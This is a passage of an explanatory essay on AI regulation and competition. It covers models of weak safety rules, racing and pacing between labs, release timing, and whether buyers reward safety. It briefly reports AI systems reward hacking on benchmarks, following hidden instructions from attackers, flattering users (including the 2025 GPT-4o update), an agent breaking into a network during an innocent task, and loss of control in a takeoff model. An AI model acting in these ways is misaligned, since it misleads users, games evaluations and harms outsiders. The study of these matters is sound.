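The best reply to this argument is that the overall increase in concentration found in the website study had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Neither study measures the value of the privacy people gained. The GDPR also applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas the American proposals for frontier AI cover only a few very large companies.

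The studies are a better guide to what would happen if legislators lowered the thresholds, or if large developers passed their duties on to customers. Baker Botts expects safety testing and incident reporting to influence future contracts between AI suppliers and their business customers, so some costs could reach small firms that the law exempts. But even a real barrier to entry would not necessarily make AI more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each company spends relatively more on safety when fewer companies are racing.

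### Rules that age badly

A regulator has to choose which tests to require before anyone knows which tests matter most. Suppose that in 2023 a legislature had required developers to ask each model a list of dangerous questions and count the harmful answers. The test would have been reasonable for chatbots, but it would have missed an agent that broke into another company's network while trying to complete an innocent task. Developers would still have had to run it, which would have left their staff less time to design a better one. A company that passed could also have shown its critics an official certificate, even though the test had missed this risk.

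Legislators can reduce this problem by writing the aim into law and letting an agency update the tests. Bullock says the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, gives the government strong powers to make detailed rules, while Anthropic's draft gives it almost none. The FRONTIER Act would therefore be easier to keep up to date, but it would also give officials more discretion, which they might misuse against a company they disliked. Requiring a judge's approval for the most drastic orders would limit that danger but would cause some delay in an emergency.

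Another objection, from the economist Kip Viscusi, is that regulators often treat new risks more strictly than familiar ones, which can keep safer products off the market. Suppose an old product kills ten people a year per million users and a new one would kill four. A regulator that allows new products to kill no more than one will reject the new product. Six more people per million users will then die each year than if it had replaced the old one. The public would blame the regulator for deaths caused by a product it approved, but will probably never hear about deaths that a rejected product would have prevented.

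Delaying a new AI model can also keep customers on a less safe one. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro resisted the same attacks far better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A three-month approval queue would have left customers with the more vulnerable model for another three months.

Viscusi's comparison is most useful when the new product replaces the old one and both have known risks. A new AI model may be harder to hijack but also much better at hacking, so customers get the improvement while outsiders bear the new danger. A regulator could allow safer products out sooner by checking only for a few extreme risks, as Amodei proposed in June. Legal pressure such as product liability also does not necessarily hold back innovation, according to a 1993 model by Viscusi and Michael Moore that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) cite in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI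 Safety Regulation*.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues show how a minimum safety standard could make a product less safe than having no standard. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular business, such as health care. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies share, but each pays for its own safety work.

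In Laufer and colleagues' simpler version, which leaves out performance, the profits are

general developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The general developer first brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the general developer receives a share δ. The cost of safety work depends on c₀ and c₁ and rises with the square of effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

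Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company earns 0.5 for every extra unit of safety. One more unit costs a company twice the amount it has already added, so each stops at 0.25, where that cost reaches 0.5. Total safety is then 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, below the 0.5 that the companies already reach. The general developer knows that the specialist must meet this requirement even if it receives a model with no safety work. If the general developer spends nothing on safety, it still gets half of 0.4, or 0.2. This is more than the 0.1875 it got before, so it stops working on safety. The specialist does just enough to comply, and total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

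| Minimum standard | General developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Total safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Finished product 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| General model 0.5, finished product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, the rule reduces total safety when the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the general developer would lose too much revenue by giving up its safety work. A minimum above 0.5 raises total safety, but the specialist does most of the safety work.

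Suitable minimums for both companies do much better. In the last row of the table, total safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this outcome by a promise, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the general developer had done its part. A binding rule prevents that. In this example, even a low minimum for the general developer prevents the backfiring. With the finished product still at 0.4, requiring 0.12 of the general developer is enough to make it choose 0.25 again.

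The effect does not depend on these numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs have this squared form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The effect also appeared when they let the companies negotiate how to split the revenue. But it does not appear in Tsoy's model, which has several competing clients and different assumptions about costs and bargaining. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the team's model does not measure any existing law.

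The model is also mainly about product safety, because the companies invest in safety only as far as it brings in revenue. If buyers paid nothing extra to protect outsiders, neither company would do any safety work, so a weak rule could not reduce it. The result is therefore a poor argument against rules on catastrophic risk, but a much better one against regulating only the businesses that use AI, which some opponents of frontier rules prefer. Rules that bind only the general developer never backfire in the model.

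### China

On 13 September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and that he wanted to keep it there. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像"特洛伊木马"，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). The safety argument behind this position is that American rules cannot bind Chinese developers. If the rules slow only American companies, Chinese companies may build equally dangerous AI a little later, where American officials cannot inspect it and under a government that Americans trust less.

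Sacks agrees, but his advice to Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the argument. The day after he told them to slow down, he warned on CBS News that China would race ahead "if we just pause all development", as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports. He may have meant that the two companies could take more care while everybody else carried on. But if they set the frontier, as he says, America's lead shrinks when they slow down, whether or not a law requires it.

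Amodei's answer is to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Developers need huge numbers of chips to train and run frontier models, so a shortage would slow Chinese companies and give American ones time for safety work. To preserve the lead, the restrictions have to delay Chinese developers at least as long as regulation delays American ones. Otherwise, three 70-day waits would use up a seven-month lead.

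Export controls may not achieve that for long. They restrict hardware, but a company can still download an open-weight model or train on the answers of an American one, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing. Smugglers will get some chips through, and Chinese buyers who cannot rely on American suppliers have more reason to fund domestic chip development. The controls could also hinder the last step in Amodei's plan, an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Chinese state media already describe his proposals as an attempt to hold China back.

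The China argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A long approval queue or a compulsory wait directly delays developers. An incident report or an embedded evaluator causes very little delay, and a security standard could protect the American lead, since a rival that stole a finished model would save months of work. Vance, who also wants to stay ahead of China, did not reject regulation in September, but said that Congress and the White House should agree on any new regime so that it would last.

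## When rivals race and when they hold back

David Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic that if they wanted AI to slow down, they could slow down themselves. Their willingness to do so depends on whether a company can benefit from holding back when its rival is free to speed up. The results from the models of Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues are mostly discouraging, but in those models each company chooses only once. Real companies watch each other and can change course, so one that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not slow down too.

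### Two companies and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest they can develop). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. It represents how capable AI can become before safety research and institutions can no longer cope. No disaster can happen while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable company passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

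The companies can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by rising together with the threshold. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. When both race, each company's profit therefore grows at α − β. When both pace, it grows at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Let λ be the hazard above the threshold, meaning the rate per year at which disaster strikes, and let r be the rate at which companies discount future profits. If the hazard is constant, each unit of current profit is worth

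racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety advances at half speed, so g = 0.5, and profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race, so α − β = 0.10. Pacing then lowers each company's profit growth by five percentage points a year, so both gain from it once the hazard exceeds the cutoff of 5% a year. If the danger increases as AI gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

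A company cannot get this outcome by slowing down alone. Suppose α is 0.30 and β is 0.20. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up 15 percentage points, half of its 30% growth, and the rival gives up nothing. Slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15% a year here. The table shows the outcomes the companies can settle into.

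| Hazard | In the example | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

Between the cutoffs, each company will do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pacing or racing. Both would prefer that they both pace, so they need only a reason to trust each other. A public agreement might be enough, even if nobody can enforce it.

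If the hazard is below 5% a year, no agreement between the companies would last, because both would rather race. Racing can still be terrible for everyone else. At a hazard of 4% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 33%. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies bore some of the harm to society.

Faster safety research also makes pacing easier. If safety advances at 80% of full speed, companies gain little by racing ahead of it, and the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 6%. Public money for safety research could therefore slow the race and also make AI safer directly.

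When one company is ahead, pacing requires it to hold back while its rival catches up at full speed, which is a lot to ask of a company whose investors have paid for its lead. Companies may also start pacing too late. Models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and the pause slows growth. With the example's numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, two equally advanced companies facing a 6% hazard will wait for safety research if it can catch up within about 11 months, and will otherwise keep racing. At an 8% hazard, the limit rises to about 27 months.

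### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

In the basic model, each company can see how capable the other's AI is. Real developers use new AI systems internally first, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and releasing it. A company that secretly speeds up can use this delay to build a lead that is permanent by the time its rival notices and starts racing too.

Companies can keep pacing despite a longer delay when the danger is greater, because a company that cheats starts a more dangerous race. In the example, with a hazard of 6% a year, pacing fails if the delay is longer than about a year. At 8%, the limit is about three years. Above 15%, the companies can keep pacing however long the delay is.

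Seeing rivals' capabilities usually raised the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but teams in that model choose only once. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, so each can punish the other for speeding up. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if companies already have some understanding that they will hold back, and otherwise more likely to do harm.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by tracking a company's internal progress. To reassure rivals, the evaluator would have to tell them how capable the company's unreleased models are. Companies may resist this because it reveals more than confirming that they follow their own safety policies. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is, which nobody knows for real AI.

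### The prize and the shared danger

Companies may go faster than is good even for themselves for two reasons. One is that whichever company gets there first may win business from the others. The other is that a disaster would hurt all of them, so each considers only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

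In Gan's model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower takeoff leaves more time to reduce the danger. If any laboratory loses control of its AI, all three lose everything they stood to gain.

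When the three laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would set the same share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint profits. The takeoff would then last 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

The gap is so large because a racing laboratory demands much more in return for waiting. In the model, a month's delay costs 0.25% in discounted profits, so a common rule accepts the delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory that waits alone removes only its own third of the danger. It therefore waits only if the same delay by everyone would remove three times as much, or 0.75 points. The contest for the prize raises the requirement much further:

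3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

Here 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything at stake. With the first value at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The share of the extra risk due to the prize depends on which force Gan removes first. If Gan first stops speed from helping to win the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If Gan instead starts by making each laboratory consider all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that considers only a third of the danger effectively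 gives three times as much weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize.

| Share of the extra risk that the contest explains | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

One laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's very slow pace by itself, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories. Even a rule that delayed everyone by at most a year would reduce the risk further, to 47%.

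Requiring more safety work also helps less than one might expect. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, each would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls, will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer help a laboratory win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance its rivals' models, so the laboratory would have to consider all the danger its research added. Openness helps here by removing the reason to hurry, whereas Zuckerberg argues that it helps by exposing faults.

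The result holds only if laboratories share their findings completely and immediately. A laboratory that published after four months would keep a four-month head start, and private research would bring back the race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings. The model includes only one danger, loss of control, so it omits criminals who might use published findings to build better hacking tools.

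The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and none of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the competition so that they would choose that share, so the importance of the prize comes partly from this assumption. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, the laboratories would go at least that fast even with no prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5% to 10%, although a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the futures those researchers had in mind. The more dependable results are that a common rule slows laboratories more than one laboratory's restraint does, and that the two forces make each other worse.

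### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

Companies also have to decide when to release their products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci consider two companies whose products may be unsafe in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026). Each can release its product now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately first and release it later if the test finds nothing wrong. If a company releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

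An example with invented numbers shows why they might release too early. Suppose private tests always detect an unsafe product. With the market to itself, a safe product earns 1 in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs its maker 1 and then leaves the market. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. The two products are fairly alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between their risks, and a company that goes first keeps 75% of the market. These are the expected profits:

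| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 0.287, B gets 0.287 | A gets 0.205, B gets 0.268 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 0.268, B gets 0.205 | A gets 0.237, B gets 0.237 |

Both companies do best if both test first, and neither would gain by releasing early if it expected the other to test. But if A expects B to release now, A earns 0.237 by doing the same and only 0.205 by testing, so both may release untested products. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the first company to release kept 90% of the market, each would release early whatever it expected the other to do, but neither would release early if that share were only 60%.

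The more alike the products are, the more tempting it is to release early. If A's product proves safe, B's probably is too, so A can expect a serious rival and will value its head start more. If the two risks were identical, keeping 75% of the market would be enough to make both companies release early regardless. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on one company's AI model often work on others', which suggests that real models are fairly alike in this sense.

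When private tests are poor, similarity can instead make companies wait for each other. If A releases its product, B learns from A's experience whether its own product is likely to be safe, and can enter later at less risk. Both may therefore hold back, each hoping the other will go first. Choi and colleagues consider this a failure because the companies' joint profits would be higher if both released. People outside the companies might disagree, since they could be harmed. When the possible harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues usually find it best for nobody to release in the first period.

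Choi and colleagues suggest using liability to align the companies' joint interests with society's. If customers gain as much from a safe product as its maker does, the company should pay for half of the total harm. A company that paid for all the harm while receiving only half the benefit would be too cautious. But even well-chosen liability does not stop the two companies from racing each other, so Choi and colleagues think direct regulation such as the European Union's AI Act may be necessary.

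The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage, an assumption that fails for open-weight models.

### People in a simulated race

In mathematical models, companies calculate what is best for them, but the people who run real companies may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play rival companies. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and included 338 in the main analysis.

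Each player faced one rival. In every round both chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned money in each round:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of this, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

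In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safe would get 59 units each. Two players who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both of the riskier groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They had also measured players' willingness to gamble beforehand, but it did not predict unsafe choices.

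The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made an unsafe choice as when it had just made a safe one.

The evidence for falling behind, the effect in the paper's title, is weak. In one version of the analysis, players who were further behind chose unsafe more often if both players had just chosen safe. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance, and it was 0.113 in a version that did not account for each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern seemed to reverse, with those ahead taking more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed, so it still needs confirming in a new experiment.

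An idealised game like this can show how people respond to a rival when everyone knows the rules, but it cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a rival and there was no group without one to compare them with. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model companies hold back because a disaster would hurt them all. Finally, strangers playing for £2 may behave very differently from a company's board.

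The finding that players copied their rivals is still useful, because pacing can depend on such reactions. A company has less reason to speed up secretly if it expects its rival to respond in kind. But a company that wrongly believes its rival has sped up could start a race by mistake.

### Which assumptions matter most

The risk depends heavily on the size of the prize for being first. In Gan's model, making the contest half as sensitive to speed lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, while making it twice as sensitive raises the risk to 81%. The lead in AI still changes often, but if recursive self-improvement let one company pull away for good, companies might race hardest just when AI was becoming most dangerous.

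Voluntary restraint also requires a danger that the companies share. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan, companies hold back only because a catastrophe would end their own profits. The Hugging Face break-in did not end any company's profits, and most attacks on hospitals would not either. Companies in these models therefore have a reason to avoid losing control of AI altogether, but little reason to prevent harms they would survive. The companies also have to agree that the danger is real. If one chief executive dismissed the risk of catastrophe, as Andreessen does, that company would keep racing, and its rivals might then lose too much by holding back.

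Governments can probably change how much rivals see of each other's work more easily than how much the winner stands to gain. For example, they could require evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased models. A rival that cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures has little reason to slow down because of them.

The number of companies is harder to change. Fudenberg and Koh assume two, as do Choi and colleagues. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Results for two companies are therefore probably too optimistic for the real race, which includes Chinese companies that may not admit American evaluators. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back might last only while their competitors were too far behind to overtake them.

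## Whether customers, investors and staff reward safety

A company has less reason to race if caution wins it business. Frazier, the law scholar who wants fierce competition, expects large firms to choose the safer of two equally capable models. Buyers would have to be able to tell which model is safer, care about the difference and switch because of it. Similar conditions apply to investors and employees.

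### What business buyers can compare

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers. In December 2026 Gray Swan, which runs the red-teaming contests, launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

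A buyer can't rely on picking the company with the best reputation for safety, because one company's models can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with hidden instructions. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, against 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. But a different Google model had a very poor result on another hazard.

It is much less clear whether businesses will pay for safety. Buyers can tell a survey that they value it without giving anything up, so their purchases are better evidence. The tracker allows one comparison, between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra launched at the same price as Fable, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that it matches Fable on Epoch's Capabilities Index. If businesses reward honest work, Astra should win customers from Fable now that they can see the tracker's results. But the gap in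 honesty between these two models may be too small for buyers to notice. The gap is large for Grok, but Grok may also differ from them in other ways that matter to buyers.

### The appeal of flattery

Rewarding safety is harder for consumers, because some unsafe behaviour is pleasant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or found fault with them. Those with the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Yet they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Across the three experiments, participants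 rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

The other person in the quarrel, like the hospital in the earlier example, is not part of the sale. He misses out on an apology and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their participants may just have disliked criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and choose which to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected if people had chosen at random. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, rather than that it gave better advice.

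In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. Hardly anyone could trace such a small, slow effect to a chatbot and switch because of it.

Users may also give lower ratings to more accurate AI. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. They then had 200 people discuss policy with one of the versions and another 198 use one to improve emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They didn't rate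 the more flattering versions significantly better than the ordinary one. A company competing for good ratings therefore has little reason to add flattery but a strong reason to keep the flattery its model already has. The emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so their preference did them no measurable harm on that task.

Dan Jurafsky, the senior author on Cheng and colleagues' study, told Stanford Report (2026) that users know models flatter them. But participants rated flattering and unflattering answers as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). This may be because people notice compliments more than missing objections. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people put less trust in chatbots they found obsequious, but their trust had almost no relation to how uncritically a chatbot agreed with them.

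Warnings can help a little. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that alerts people to risks while they use a chatbot. In a follow-up, 27 of 45 participants reported more caution, more scrutiny or less trust even when the tool was off. A company that profits from its users' trust has little reason to build such a tool into its own chatbot.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

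Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and none that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's, and they liked it. OpenAI followed the users rather than the testers and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

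OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after monitoring early use and feedback. Real use exposed the fault quickly, which is a fair point in favour of gradual release. But users' approval had helped to cause the fault, first in training and then in the decision to launch. OpenAI's remedy was to rely less on that approval, and it promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

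Public complaint led OpenAI to withdraw only the version of GPT-4o that flattered users most obviously. Subtler but still harmful flattery had been in the product all along. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the flattering answers in one of their experiments came from the GPT-4o of November 2024, months before the update that caused the backlash, and were enough to change how people judged a quarrel.

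### The Pentagon contract

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The clearest market effect of the dispute is therefore that Anthropic lost a very large customer because of a safeguard.

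Other customers may have come to Claude because of the refusal, but Anthropic's revenue cannot show how many, because the company was also growing fast and improving its models. A new subscriber might have admired Anthropic's stand, heard of Claude for the first time in the news, or wanted help with coding. To separate these motives, a researcher could compare sign-ups just before and after the refusal in places where the dispute was big news and places where it wasn't, and check whether the new subscribers stayed.

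Customers who did switch on principle could not see what they were supporting. Interviewers later pressed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that even he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

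### Investors and insurers

The summer's break-ins did not prevent Anthropic's huge share sale in November, though investors might have paid more without them. Economists usually estimate such effects with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement expected from the wider market's. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and it falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, the news probably lowered its price by about 3%, or $39 billion for a company worth $1.3 trillion.

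Nobody can do this calculation for the effect of the summer's break-ins on OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had publicly traded shares at the time. Google did, but its share price is hard to interpret, because a rival's accident could lower it by frightening people about AI or raise it by sending customers to Google. The first serious incident since Anthropic's listing will provide a better test.

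Even if investors were well informed, a company's share price would reflect only its own losses. If they saw a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt a company worth $1.3 trillion, its value should fall by about $13 billion. The fall would be the same whether outsiders stood to lose $2 trillion or $200 trillion, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

Insurers have more reason to care about outsiders, since liability policies pay for harm to other people. An insurer that charged careless companies more would give them a reason to improve. But insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and they need to avoid having all their clients claim at once. Suppose 10,000 clients each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If they all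 rely on one AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it harms every one of them, the average is still 100 claims a year, but a year in which the flaw causes harm will bring 10,000 claims, costing $10 billion.

Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business without this cover may use AI more cautiously. But a blanket exclusion doesn't give it the reason to choose a safer model that a lower premium for using one would.

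### What staff know

Unlike customers and most investors, employees can see a company's training runs and internal incidents. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested and that his posts drew more than 100 million views. Amodei called for slower development the same month, but the break-ins had given him separate reasons to do so.

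Coxon gave up money to leave, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. Employees who sign an open letter risk less, so each signature is weaker evidence of sincerity. But a long list of names is better evidence than one resignation of how widely colleagues share a concern. Resignations can also backfire, because if the most worried people leave a careless company, those who remain will put less pressure on it.

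The evidence that safety helps with hiring is mostly Amodei's own account of what recruits told Anthropic, and he cannot know how many would have joined anyway. A stronger test would be whether candidates with offers from two companies choose differently when one company changes a safety policy but not its pay.

Staff can inform the market only if they are free to speak. The Future of Life Institute finds Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

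### Safety grades and commercial success

For the summer 2026 edition of the Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used evidence up to 3 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Scores are out of 4.3. Existential safety covers a company's plans for preventing catastrophe, including its technical research.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the Institute's survey |
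|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The three companies that lead the market also have the three highest safety grades. Safety may help them attract customers, but it is just as plausible that their success funds their safety work. Anthropic can afford safety researchers and outside testers partly because its models sell. Talented staff could also produce both better models and better safety work. If safety increases sales, competition gives rivals a reason to copy it. But if safety work depends on revenue from sales, a price war could shrink its budget.

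The grades also partly measure openness. The five companies that answered the Institute's survey have the five highest scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. Nine companies are also too few to separate the effects of safety from those of size, country and ability.

An experiment could provide stronger evidence than a correlation about whether safety grades affect purchases. Researchers could show the grades to a random selection of business buyers and compare their purchases with those of other buyers. Buyers would still have to remember that the grades describe companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model works in use.

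### Which harms buyers can see

Buyers can see outages, obvious flattery and wrong answers that cost them money. Published tests also let them compare how often agents cheat at their tasks or follow hidden instructions from strangers. They can rarely see a model quietly agreeing with them, accidents inside a developer's own systems or attacks by other customers.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most exposed to AI's harms, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Of the two exposed groups, only users can switch to a competitor's product.

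Published tests can also help buyers who want a dangerous model. Gray Swan's tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, and a terrorist could use that information.

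## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

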